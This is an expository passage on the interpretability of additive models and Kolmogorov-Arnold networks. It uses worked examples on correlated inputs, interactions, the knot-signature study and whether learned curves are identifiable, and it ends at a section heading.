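The differences in AUC are far smaller than the variation between runs, so neither question can be answered by comparing accuracy. Chang and colleagues warn that a flat race curve may only mean that the model captures the effect of race through other inputs. They prefer methods that spread effects over many inputs, because these reveal a possible bias. Models that concentrate on a few inputs can also predict poorly for small groups. On census income data, the concentrating method had 5% higher prediction loss overall than a method that takes the inputs in turn, but 19% higher loss for the 271 people in the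 smallest racial category.

### Two inputs with the same information

A small example shows how equally accurate models can disagree so much. Suppose two inputs are always equal (x₁ = x₂ = x), and x has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The three models below always make the same prediction.

| f₁ | f₂ | Prediction | Correlation of contributions (absolute) | Average squared contribution |
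|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 2x | 1 | 1 |
| 3x | −x | 2x | 1 | 5 |
| 2x | 0 | 2x | 0 | 2 |

Depending on the model, the second input raises the output, lowers it or has no effect. Each curve describes its own model exactly. But like the skewness curve for banknotes, it shows the effect of changing one input alone, which never happens in this data.

Real inputs are rarely identical, but strongly correlated inputs cause almost the same problem. If x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the predictions of the first two models differ by 2(x₂ − x₁). The mean squared difference is 0.08, while the predictions have a variance of about 4, so a modest amount of noise can hide the difference.

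One input can duplicate the information in another even when the two are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) used a random number Z as one input and its absolute value |Z| as the other. These have zero correlation, but a V-shaped curve turns the first into a copy of the second. Statisticians call this concurvity. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes two versions of it. More data cannot separate the curves if one input is a function of the other, but it can help if the curves are merely flexible enough to match each other at the training points. Even when the curves can be separated, stronger dependence between the inputs amplifies the errors in each curve.

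Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training error, equal to the average absolute correlation between the contributions of every pair of inputs. In the table, this favours the third model, with curves 2x and 0. They tested the penalty on California Housing, a dataset for predicting house prices by district, with 60 random starts for each setting. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, but both became small when it was added. The importance of each input also varied less from start to start. The typical prediction error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other inputs, hardly changed.

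However, the penalty is the same for (2x, 0) and (0, 2x). When Siems and colleagues tried it on two identical inputs, the model relied on one or the other depending on its random start. On housing data, the importance of longitude, latitude and other strongly correlated inputs similarly split into two clusters. Agarwal and colleagues instead penalize the average squared contribution, which favours (x, x). They also switch off whole inputs at random during training, which encourages the model to share an effect among correlated inputs. So when several sets of curves fit the data equally well, the choice of penalty can determine which set a reader sees.

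This matters for the proposal to delete a race curve. Suppose x₂ is race and x₁ is an input that closely tracks it. Deleting f₂ halves the joint effect in the first model in the table and doesn't change it in the third. In the second model, it makes the effect larger, changing the prediction from 2x to 3x.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that choosing a small set of inputs doesn't solve the problem. They generated data from

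y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise,

where x₅ was itself x₃² plus a little noise. A model with inputs 1, 5 and 6 had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing input 5 with input 3 gave 0.539, because x₃⁶ is nearly the same as x₅³. The noise alone accounts for 0.5, and the gap between the models is about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the second model would conclude that x₃ affects y directly. That isn't how the data arose, although changing x₃ would indeed change y by way of x₅.

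### Effects that need two inputs

Additive models can also miss an input's effect completely. Suppose y = x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1:

| x₁ | x₂ | y | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The average of y is 0 whether x₁ is 1 or −1, so the best curve for x₁ is flat. The best curve for x₂ is also flat, although the two inputs together determine y completely. Both curves are flat for any independent inputs that average zero, because the average of y at a given x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂. If x₂ averages 2 instead, the best curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope 2. The true slope is the value of x₂, which varies, but the fitted line looks like an ordinary effect of x₁. If the two inputs are always equal, the product x₁x₂ is x₁², which an additive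 model fits perfectly without any sign of an interaction.

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) offers a simple test for interactions in any trained model. The test swaps the value of one input between two cases, then subtracts the sum of the model's outputs for the swapped cases from the sum for the original cases. In an additive model the result is always 0, because each contribution is added once and subtracted once. For the product of two inputs, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as the original cases, the result is 1 + 1 − (−1) − (−1) = 4.

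Di Cecco also uses the average square of this result as a training penalty, which pushes an ordinary network towards additivity. On California Housing, a mild penalty removed 91% of the interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing all of the interaction raises the error much more. In a comparison of larger networks, a neural additive model had an error of 0.388, against 0.282 for an unrestricted network. Di Cecco attributes the gap mainly to location, because the value of a house depends on latitude and longitude jointly.

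An additive model can be more accurate than an unrestricted network. On three small medical datasets, with 303 to 768 patients, nearly every additive model beat the unrestricted network, which probably overfitted. On a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, the best additive model, built from trees, had half the unrestricted network's error. But a neural additive model did worse than the unrestricted network on the same data, so accuracy also depends on how the additive model is fitted.

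*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes the usual remedy for missed interactions, which is to add functions of two inputs, f_jk(x_j, x_k), that can be drawn as heat maps. The pneumonia model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs. One of the ten showed that among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, whereas among the others, risk rose with age. With such pairs in the model, the age curve alone no longer gives the full effect of a change in age, because the values from the heat maps that involve age change too.

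Pairs create another ambiguity, because a function of two inputs can absorb part of either input's curve. Zhang and colleagues describe a common solution, which requires each two-input function to average zero over each of its inputs. This determines how to divide the effect when the inputs are independent, but not when they depend on each other. Pairs can also be unreliable for lack of suitable data. Kuskova (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, proves that interactions in time-series models are identifiable only when the data's coverage of input combinations meets certain conditions. In data on countries' development, coverage was good, but different random starts still led to different interactions. Kuskova takes this instability as a sign that the data contain no interaction the method can reliably recover.

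Other recent designs adjust the model's flexibility. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) adds a penalty that controls how far the model may depart from additivity. On simulated additive data, the model recovered the true pattern without adding extra structure. *BAM* (2026) restricts each two-input function to a compact formula, on the grounds that free-form curves can be hard to interpret even when they are exact.

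### Which bends are real?

Chang and colleagues tested whether additive models recover the right curves. They kept the inputs of real datasets, generated new outcomes from a known additive model, and fitted other models to the resulting data. Each method did best on curves like its own. Splines, for example, recovered smooth curves but missed sudden jumps. Splines in particular often predicted well despite having the wrong curves.

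In real intensive-care data, risk drops slightly when systolic blood pressure passes 175, 200 and 225. Both Agarwal and colleagues and Chang and colleagues attribute these drops to doctors starting stronger treatment at those round numbers. But when Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The treatment explanation may be correct. The neural additive model has jumps at the same places, but it isn't fully independent support because it used units designed to fit jumps.

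Di Cecco's results are more encouraging. On California Housing, additive models fitted in quite different ways, some with neural networks and one with trees, learned curves of much the same shape, so the shapes are unlikely to be an artifact of any one method. Correlated inputs are still a problem, since most of the instability that Siems and colleagues found on the same dataset involved those inputs.

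### Looking at many good models

Plotting a band around a curve gives readers some warning that parts of it may be unreliable. Caruana and colleagues drew error bars from 100 models, each trained on a different random sample of the patients. Pneumonia risk appeared to fall after the age of 100, but the error bars at those ages were wide enough to allow a flat line. Bayesian versions of neural additive models calculate a similar band from a single trained model.

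A band from one training method can be too narrow, because all the models in it share that method's biases. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, look for every model nearly as good as the best. They divide each input's range into intervals and give the curve one height per interval, so a model is a list of heights. The lists with a loss below a chosen limit form a region, which they approximate with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. For regression with squared error, *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows that the region is exactly an ellipsoid.

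Suppose the two correlated inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and the true relationship is y = x₁ + x₂. Consider all models of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose mean squared error is within 0.02 of the best. Among these models, w₁ can be anywhere from about 0 to 2, as long as w₂ makes up the difference, but the sum of the two weights must stay between 1.86 and 2.14. The data therefore barely constrain either curve alone but fix the joint effect quite precisely, so a careful reader should report the joint effect.

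Zhong and colleagues can use the ellipsoid to calculate the smallest and largest importance an input has in any good model. If the smallest is high, the input matters in every good model. They can also check whether a jump in a curve persists across good models, and whether a model is still good after an expert redraws one of its curves. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend giving experts a set of models to choose from.

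None of this would have exposed the asthma problem. The rule-based system, logistic regression and the additive model all learned to associate asthma with lower risk because that pattern was in the records. A band around the asthma curve would probably have made it look more trustworthy. Recognising the danger required knowing how hospitals treat asthma, and intensive care wasn't among the 46 inputs.

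## Knot invariants: which inputs a Kolmogorov-Arnold network uses

An additive model has a single layer of curves, so it misses effects that depend on two inputs together. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) can capture these effects by stacking several such layers. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed the modern version and used it to study which properties of a knot predict another property. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) lists later uses, such as searching for physical laws and solving differential equations.

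### Layers of curves

If the values in one layer of a KAN are x₁ to x_n, unit j in the next layer adds up its edge functions:

φ_j1(x₁) + φ_j2(x₂) + … + φ_jn(x_n).

A layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m curves. Liu and colleagues describe a network's shape by listing the number of units in each layer. A [2, 1, 1] network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, so it has three curves. Those are enough to compute exp(sin(πx) + y²), their standard test function. The two edges into the hidden unit learn sin(πx) and y², and the last edge learns the exponential. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the hidden unit's value is 1 + 1 = 2, and the output is e², about 7.39.

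The theorem behind the banknote network covers only two layers of curves and allows curves too jagged for any network to learn in practice. Liu and colleagues instead use as many layers and units as the task seems to need. They expect that some such network can represent most functions in science with smooth curves, but they know of no theorem that guarantees this for deeper networks.

### What an edge function is made of

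Each edge function has two parts:

φ(x) = w_b·x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s·(c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …).

The first part is a rounded rectifier called SiLU. The second is a spline, which is a sum of fixed bumps B scaled by learned heights c. A cubic spline with grid size G has G + 3 bumps. Each bump covers at most four neighbouring intervals, so a data point changes the spline only near its own position.

The c's start close to zero, so every curve starts as a scaled SiLU. The SiLU term makes training easier. After ten training steps on the test function, networks with it had found the right curves, while networks without it had not. But a rounded rectifier on an edge may just be the starting shape. Far outside the grid, the curve is only the scaled SiLU.

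The grid has to cover the range of inputs, which changes during training as earlier layers change. The conference version of *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with G = 5, where the grid points start at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If the data produce values from −3 to 3, the procedure moves the points to −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3 and fits a new spline to the old one. Because the smallest and largest values set the ends, one outlier can leave most of the grid with almost no data. A single value of 30 would stretch the grid from −3 to 30, and almost all the data would fall in the first interval, where the spline is a single cubic curve.

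Training can also switch to a finer grid partway through. If a function can be represented with smooth enough curves, the best achievable error falls with the fourth power of the grid size G, so doubling G can reduce it 16-fold. With limited data, though, too fine a grid leads to overfitting. Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] network on 1,000 points from the test function. The error on new data was lowest at a grid size of about 50 and then rose, even as the training error kept falling. Too coarse a grid also makes a network harder to read, because it then takes several simple curves to represent what one curve could on a finer grid.

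### Removing edges and units

Nobody knows the right shape for a network in advance, so Liu and colleagues start with one that is too large and penalise its curves. They define the size of an edge function as the average of |φ(x)| over the data. The penalty for a layer has two terms. One is the total size of its edges, and the other is the entropy

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where p is an edge's share of the total.

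Suppose a layer has four edges. If each has size 1, the total is 4 and the entropy is 1.39. If one has size 3.7 and the others 0.1, the total is still 4, but the entropy falls to 0.35. So the entropy term favours a few large edges over many medium ones. Liu and colleagues found many duplicate curves without it.

The strength of the penalty partly determines how many units remain active. When Liu and colleagues trained a network with five hidden units on the test function without a penalty, all five stayed active and some were very similar. A weak penalty left two units, identical except for their sign. A penalty 100 times stronger left one, which is enough to represent the formula. Some random starts still ended with more units than necessary.

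Pruning then keeps a hidden unit only if its largest incoming edge and its largest outgoing edge are both larger than 0.01. A diagram shows the remaining edges, with larger ones drawn darker. Darkness follows tanh(3 × size), so an edge of size 0.1 has 29% of the full darkness, and edges of size 1 and size 5 look the same.

A physics problem with a known answer gives some reason to trust these diagrams. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to predict whether the electron states in two model materials spread out or stay in one place. Each network had four inputs, including a phase that doesn't appear in the theoretical formula for the boundary between the two cases. The networks reached accuracies of 98.7% and 98.4%, and neither used the phase.

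### Is a KAN an ordinary network in disguise?

One objection is that a KAN is only an ordinary network with spline activation functions. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues call it a reasonable criticism that each kind of network can be rewritten as the other.

An edge function is a weighted sum of the bumps and the SiLU, which are fixed functions. A KAN layer is therefore equivalent to a layer that applies these functions to every input, followed by ordinary weights. The knot network described below has shape [17, 1, 14], with six bumps and one SiLU per edge. Its hidden unit is a weighted sum of 17 × 7 = 119 numbers, and each of its 14 outputs is a weighted sum of seven. The total is 217 weights, consistent with the count of about 200 that Liu and colleagues give. Conversely, a neuron that computes s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) is a KAN unit with two straight edges, followed by an edge with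 the curve s.

An ordinary network can compute anything a KAN can, but a reader sees the calculation grouped differently in a KAN. Seven weights that belong to one input appear as one curve. In the first layer, the curve's horizontal axis is a named quantity instead of a mixture of several. An input to a KAN can also affect two units differently, for example by raising one steadily and the other only beyond a threshold.

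Liu and colleagues compared the two arrangements by building networks with the same kind of spline inside neurons and ordinary weights between them. These networks were much harder to interpret on the small formulas that KANs had represented clearly. They suspect that the weights leave too much freedom, which lets many different curves work equally well. They compared the diagrams only informally and call the comparison preliminary.

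The advantage is smaller beyond the first layer, because the horizontal axis there is a sum of earlier curves' outputs, which must itself be explained. For example, a KAN trained to multiply two numbers used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). One hidden unit computed x + y and the other x² + y², and as with the two parabolas in the first section, no single curve showed a product. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up, adds units that multiply two values instead of adding them. With one such unit, the network learned the product using only straight lines as curves.

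The number of curves also grows quickly. On handwritten digits, a KAN with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for an ordinary network of the same shape. The KAN had 79,400 curves, far too many to inspect, and took 436 seconds to train, while the ordinary network took 8.

### Predicting the signature of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under such deformations. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is an even whole number for every knot. Others are geometric. For many knots, the space around the knot has a natural curved geometry, and lengths and volumes measured in it are invariants.

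In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a link between the two kinds. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric invariants, then measured which inputs it responded to most. Three stood out, and all three describe a tube-shaped surface around the knot. The longitudinal translation λ measures the distance along the tube. The meridional translation μ describes the way around it and is a complex number, so it supplies two inputs, its real part μᵣ and its imaginary part μᵢ. The mathematicians on the project then found that a quantity they called the slope,

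λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²),

closely tracks the signature, and they proved a bound on the difference between the slope and twice the signature.

Liu and colleagues repeated the prediction task with 17 invariants as inputs and 14 possible signatures as outputs. Their KAN has a single hidden unit, an additive model that sums 17 curves, one for each invariant. Another 14 curves turn this sum into a score for each signature, and the network predicts the signature with the highest score. The prediction therefore depends on the invariants only through this sum.

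| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's network, four layers, width 300 | about 300,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN, 17 inputs | about 200 | 81.6% |
| KAN, 3 inputs | about 100 | 78.2% |

In the diagram of the 17-input network, the edge from μᵣ was dark, the edges from μᵢ and λ were fainter, and the rest were nearly invisible. Liu and colleagues then trained a new network on only those three inputs (last row of the table). This retraining is better evidence than the diagram because it shows that the three inputs are enough for most of the accuracy. The other 14 inputs still matter slightly, together adding 3.4 percentage points.

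The small number of parameters has less to do with KANs than the table suggests. Soon after the paper first appeared, a group at Georgia Tech reached 80% accuracy with an ordinary network of 60 parameters. Liu and colleagues report this themselves and conclude that many scientific problems may need less computing power than people assume. The task is easy for a small model, and any small model is easier to read than one with 300,000 parameters.

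### Real part or imaginary part?

The two projects picked out the same three inputs but ranked them differently. Liu and colleagues report that DeepMind's analysis found that the signature depends mostly on μᵢ, while the KAN relied mostly on μᵣ. They suggest that subtle choices in the methods could explain the difference, and ran further tests.

In the first test, a network given only μᵣ reached 65.0% accuracy, and one given only μᵢ reached 43.8%, so μᵣ is the more useful input on its own. Part of the 43.8% may come from predicting common signatures more often, which requires no information about the knot.

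In the second, they converted trained KANs into formulas for the signature. The table compares these with DeepMind's slope.

| Formula | Inputs it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, found by mathematicians | μᵣ, μᵢ, λ | 83.1% |
| From a [3, 1] KAN | μᵣ, μᵢ, λ | 62.6% |
| From a [3, 1, 1] KAN | μᵣ, μᵢ, λ | 71.9% |
| From a [3, 2, 1] KAN | μᵣ, μᵢ, λ | 84.0% |
| From a [3, 2, 1] KAN, refitted as a quotient | μᵣ, μᵢ, λ | 82.8% |
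| One [3, 1] KAN divided by another | μᵣ, λ | 77.8% |

The formula in the last row could have used μᵢ, but training left it out. The formula still does almost as well as the three-input KAN, which is further evidence that μᵣ matters more. But the best formulas all use μᵢ, and the quotient that includes it scores 5 points higher than the one that doesn't. The two quotients also differ in other ways, so μᵢ may not account for the whole gap.

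The slope formula itself suggests why the rankings disagree. Here are some invented values, with λ = 10:

| μᵣ | μᵢ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.18 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −4 |
| −0.5 | 2 | −1.18 |

The sign of the slope depends only on μᵣ. A larger μᵢ moves the slope towards zero, which lowers a positive slope and raises a negative one. If both signs of μᵣ are equally common, the average slope is 0 for every value of μᵢ, as with the product x₁x₂, where the best additive curves were flat. A KAN with one hidden unit has to add a curve for μᵢ to a curve for μᵣ, so it can't easily lower positive slopes while raising negative ones. μᵢ would therefore look weak in the network even if the slope formula were exactly right. The same applies to λ, which moves both positive and negative slopes away from zero, and the edge from λ was also faint.

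The accuracies in the formula table fit this explanation. Adding a second hidden unit raised accuracy from 71.9% to 84.0%, a much larger gain than one would expect if the inputs acted independently.

DeepMind's method, gradient saliency, measures how strongly a network's output responds to a small change in each input. If it ignores the direction of the response, opposite effects don't cancel. Starting from μᵣ = 0.5 and μᵢ = 1, adding 0.1 to μᵣ raises the slope by 0.41, while adding 0.1 to μᵢ lowers it by 0.58, so μᵢ is more important by this measure. Starting from μᵣ = 0.1 instead, the changes are 0.93 in size for μᵣ and 0.17 for μᵢ, so μᵣ is more important. The same formula can produce either ranking, depending on which knots are in the data.

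The single-input tests identify which part of μ predicts better by itself. They don't show that DeepMind's ranking was wrong, because that ranking was about an input's effect in combination with the others. A closer comparison would remove one input at a time from the three-input network and use at least two hidden units.

### Searching without a chosen output

DeepMind's researchers decided in advance to predict the signature. The 18 invariants can be divided into inputs and outputs in 262,142 ways, most of which would not reveal a useful relation. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid choosing outputs in advance by treating all 18 as inputs and looking for any relation among them.

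They turned this into a classification task. Real knots form one class. For the other, they shuffled each invariant separately among the knots, so each column kept its usual values but lost its connection to the rest. A KAN with one hidden unit then had to tell real knots from shuffled ones. They fixed its last edge as a narrow peak at zero, so the network could recognise a real knot only by making its 18 curves add up to about 0:

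g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₈(x₁₈) ≈ 0.

If most of the curves are flat, the remaining ones describe a relation between a few invariants.

In a trial with invented data, six variables contained two separate relations. One random start found the first relation and another start found the second. A single network can therefore miss a relation that is plainly in the data, and the method needs many runs. For the knots, Liu and colleagues used 100 random starts at each of two penalty strengths. The resulting 200 networks fell into three groups:

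- The first group linked the signature to μᵣ and λ. This is DeepMind's relation again, and again without μᵢ.
- The second linked the cusp volume V, the volume of a region next to the knot, to μᵣ and λ. All three curves looked like logarithms, which gives log V = log μᵣ + log λ, or V = μᵣλ. Liu and colleagues say that this is true by definition.
- The third linked the length of a short closed path, called a geodesic, to the injectivity radius, another measure of distance. The two curves had the same shape with opposite signs.

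The curves in the third group suggest that the geodesic's length is a fixed multiple of the radius. When Liu and colleagues plotted the two against each other, they found only that the length is at most twice the radius. Mathematicians already knew this too. An approximate relation was enough for the network, which only had to separate real knots from shuffled ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their results are probably reliable but include no new discoveries. Rediscovering known relations is still a useful test, because the search used no prior information about which invariants are related. But the search can find only relations that a sum of one-variable functions can at least approximate.

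The second relation also looks mislabelled, and probably involves μᵢ rather than μᵣ. The translations λ and μ form two sides of a parallelogram, and the cusp volume is proportional to its area. If λ lies along the real axis, the area is λ times the parallelogram's height, which is the imaginary part of μ. A logarithm also needs positive numbers, whereas μᵣ must take both signs for the slope to match both positive and negative signatures. A label swap throughout the study, which could have explained the disagreement with DeepMind, seems unlikely because the slope formula would then never give a negative value and could hardly have reached 83.1%.

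This relation makes the 17-input network harder to interpret, whichever part of μ it involves. The inputs included V, λ and both parts of μ, so the network could get one part of μ either directly or from V and λ. A faint edge may therefore mean only that the network got the same information from other inputs, as can happen with correlated inputs in additive models.

### Large edges that do nothing

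A KAN diagram draws an edge darker when its function is larger, but size can be a misleading measure of importance. The unit that the edge leads to may have no effect on later layers. The scale of a hidden unit is also arbitrary, like the height of a neuron's curve. Making every curve into the unit three times as tall and every curve out of it three times as wide makes the incoming edges look more important without changing the network's output.

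*KAN 2.0* replaces size with an attribution score, which it calculates backwards from the output. It measures the variation of each edge's output and each unit's value by their standard deviations over the data. A flat curve then counts as zero, however high it is. The calculation has three rules:

1. Every output unit has a score of 1.
2. An edge's score is the score of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the edge's variation and divided by that unit's variation.
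3. A hidden unit's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges.

Suppose a network has three independent inputs and two hidden units. The first hidden unit receives only x₁, and the second receives x₂ and x₃. The curve from the first hidden unit to the output is flat, so the output depends only on the second. By the rules above, the first hidden unit has a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. The three edges from the inputs then have these scores:

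| Edge | Variation of the edge | Variation of its unit | Score of its unit | Score of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| From x₂ | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| From x₃ | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |

Changing x₁ has no effect on the output, but it ranks as the most important input by far when importance is measured by variation alone. It ranks last by attribution score. The scores of x₂ and x₃ add up to more than 1 because, for independent inputs, the squares of the standard deviations add, not the standard deviations themselves. This is also why the second unit's variation is 5 rather than 7.

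*KAN 2.0* tests the attribution score on two known formulas. For exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²), the network's first layer had many sizeable edges that did not contribute to the output, and using the score removed them from the diagram. In (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², all four inputs matter equally. The attribution score ranked them equally, but edge size made x₃ and x₄ look more important than x₁ and x₂. The arbitrary scale of hidden units could produce this error.

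The score can still overstate an edge's importance. Suppose one edge adds either −5 or 5 to a unit, another adds something between −1 and 1, and the next curve depends only on whether the total is positive. The second edge can never change the output, but if its values are evenly spread, its score is about 0.11 times the unit's. Correlated inputs cause larger errors. If two inputs are always equal and their edges contribute x and −0.9x, the contributions nearly cancel, and the unit varies by only a tenth as much as x. The edges still get 10 and 9 times the unit's score.

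The correction would hardly matter for the knot network. All 17 input edges lead to the same hidden unit, so rule 2 multiplies their variations by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The order could differ from the one in Liu and colleagues' diagram only if some curves had a large constant height. The faint edge from μᵢ would stay faint, because the attribution score describes the network as trained, and a network with one hidden unit makes little use of μᵢ.

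## Different curves that give the same predictions

The scale of a hidden unit in a KAN is only one of the things that a network's predictions fail to determine. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, work out several others for networks of the form

f(x) = g₁(ψ₁₁(x₁) + … + ψ₁d(x_d)) + … + g_Q(ψ_Q1(x₁) + … + ψ_Qd(x_d)).

Each of the Q units adds up its inner curves ψ, one for each of the d inputs, and applies its outer curve g to the sum. The banknote network had this form, with two units and five inputs. (Wei Liu wrote this paper. "Liu and colleagues" below still means the group Ziming Liu led in the work on KANs.) A network's curves are identifiable if no other set of curves gives the same output for every input.

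### Shifting, rescaling, warping and mixing

A single unit can compute exp(x₁ + x₂²) with inner curves x₁ and x₂² and an exponential outer curve. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the inner curves sum to 2 and the output is e².

Shifting adds a constant c to an inner curve and subtracts it from the outer curve's input, so ψ becomes ψ + c and g(u) becomes g(u − c). If the curve for x₁ is x₁ + 3 and the outer curve is exp(u − 3), the sum at the same point is 5, but the output is still exp(5 − 3) = e². As in additive models, a designer can remove this freedom by centring every inner curve so that its average is zero.

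Rescaling multiplies all of a unit's inner curves by a number a, which can be negative, and replaces g(u) with g(u/a). With a = −2, the inner curves are −2x₁ and −2x₂², and the outer curve is exp(−u/2). The sum is now −4 and the output is again e², but the rising line now falls and the U is upside down. Liu, Chatzi and Lai point out that centring doesn't prevent this, because a curve that averages zero still does so after multiplication by a. Units that multiply their inputs, like those in *KAN 2.0*, can be rescaled in even more ways, since one curve can be tripled and another divided by three without changing the outer curve.

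When a unit has only one input, its inner curve ψ can be warped into h(ψ), where h is any continuous function that always rises or always falls, as long as the outer curve first undoes h. For example, for inputs between 0 and 1, a unit can compute x⁶ by squaring and then cubing, by cubing and then squaring, or by passing x through unchanged and taking the sixth power. A reader could therefore see a parabola, a cubic or a straight line on the same edge.

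Units with one input turn up in KANs that have more layers than they need. Liu and colleagues fitted their standard test function, exp(sin(πx) + y²), with networks of three and four layers, although two are enough. Some of the extra edges became almost straight lines, which do no harm. This happened easily when each edge function started as a straight line, but training from the usual SiLU start could still leave a complicated network, even with the penalty on edge size. Warping can make an extra layer misleading. For example, the final exponential could appear as exp(u/2) on one edge and a square on the next, so that neither curve is the exponential in the formula.

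Mixing moves part of a curve from one unit to another. It works when the outer curves are straight lines, because the units' contributions then add up. Suppose two units both have the outer curve g(u) = u, and their curves for x₁ are x₁² and 0. Adding any function h(x₁) to the first curve and subtracting it from the second leaves their sum unchanged. With h(x₁) = sin(20x₁), the curves become x₁² + sin(20x₁) and −sin(20x₁), which both wiggle rapidly but still add up to x₁².

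The same problem arises when the outer curves are only nearly straight. If the first one is u + 0.01u² and u stays between −1 and 1, moving a wiggle of height 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.0021, which is too small to notice in noisy data.

Additive models have a similar problem when their inputs are correlated, but independent inputs would determine their curves. Here, different curves can give the same predictions even with independent inputs and unlimited data.

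### When a single unit is identifiable

Liu, Chatzi and Lai also prove a positive result. Suppose two networks with one unit each give the same output for essentially every combination of inputs, and that:

- all the curves are continuous;
- at least two of the inner curves aren't constant;
- both outer curves always rise or always fall over the values they receive.

Then the inner curves are the same up to shifting and rescaling: ψ̃_j = a·ψ_j + b_j, with the same a for every input. If every inner curve is also centred, and their average squares add up to 1, then each b_j is 0 and a is either 1 or −1. The only remaining choice is whether to turn all the inner curves upside down together and mirror the outer curve.

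The proof starts by comparing the sums inside the two units, T and T̃. Because the outer curves never level off or turn back, each output corresponds to exactly one sum, so T determines T̃. Call this relationship T̃ = h(T). Next, if ψ₁ has the same height at two values of x₁, swapping one value for the other leaves T unchanged and therefore T̃ as well, so ψ̃₁ must also have equal heights there. That makes ψ̃₁ a function of ψ₁, say A₁(ψ₁), and likewise ψ̃₂ = A₂(ψ₂). With the other inputs fixed, and leaving out constants,

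h(u + v) = A₁(u) + A₂(v)

for all heights u of ψ₁ and v of ψ₂. This is known as Pexider's equation. Raising u by a small step and lowering v by the same step leaves the left side unchanged, so what A₁ gains on the right, A₂ must lose. This holds whatever the starting values of u and v, so A₁ gains the same amount from a step of that size wherever the step begins. A continuous function with this property is a straight line, so A₁ can only shift and rescale.

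The second input rules out warping. Squaring both curves in x₁ + x₂ gives x₁² + x₂². The points (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same original sum, 1, but their squares add up to 1 and 0.5. No outer curve can undo the warp, because it would have to give the same output for 1 and 0.5 at these points but different outputs for 1 and 0.5 at other points.

The condition on the outer curve matters too. Suppose the unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) for inputs between 0 and 1. When x₁ is below 0.5, the output is 0 whatever x₂ is, so the curve for x₁ can take any shape there that stays at or below 0.5. The banknote network's main outer curve is also nearly flat in places, and there the classifications do little to determine the inner curves.

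The knot networks with one hidden unit come closer to meeting the conditions. But the proof compares networks on every combination of inputs, while real knots produce only some of them, and several of the invariants depend on each other.

### Several units

Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave open the case of two or more units. They expect that a proof would have to exclude sums T that are shifted, rescaled or added versions of one another.

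More is known about ordinary neurons with learned activation functions, whose inner curves are straight lines. According to *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020), if k neurons have known weights that point in different directions, then under mild conditions the predictions determine their curves up to polynomials of degree at most k − 2. With two neurons, only a constant can be shifted from one curve to the other, so the two parabolas that produced a product in the first section are fixed up to that constant, given their weights. With three, straight lines can be shifted as well. If the pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, adding z to the first two curves and subtracting it from the third leaves the predictions unchanged.

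The ring network had six hidden neurons, so polynomials up to degree 4 can be moved between their curves without changing the total. The invented two-peaked curve from the section on that network, 2t² − t⁴, is such a polynomial. Because the six neurons are evenly spaced, adding t⁴ to every other curve and subtracting it from the rest leaves the total unchanged. Three neurons would then have a parabola, 2t², and the other three would have 2t² − 2t⁴. A ring therefore doesn't require six matching curves, even when the neurons' directions and their total are fixed, so the match in that network reflects how it was trained.

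There is less ambiguity when no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the other neurons' weights. Each neuron then has an input direction that changes its pre-activation and no other neuron's, so moving the input along that direction traces the neuron's curve up to a constant. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (2018) recovers curves this way and fixes the constants by requiring every curve to pass through zero at zero. This can work only if there are no more neurons than inputs, and the weights have to be found first.

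### Better predictions, unsettled curves

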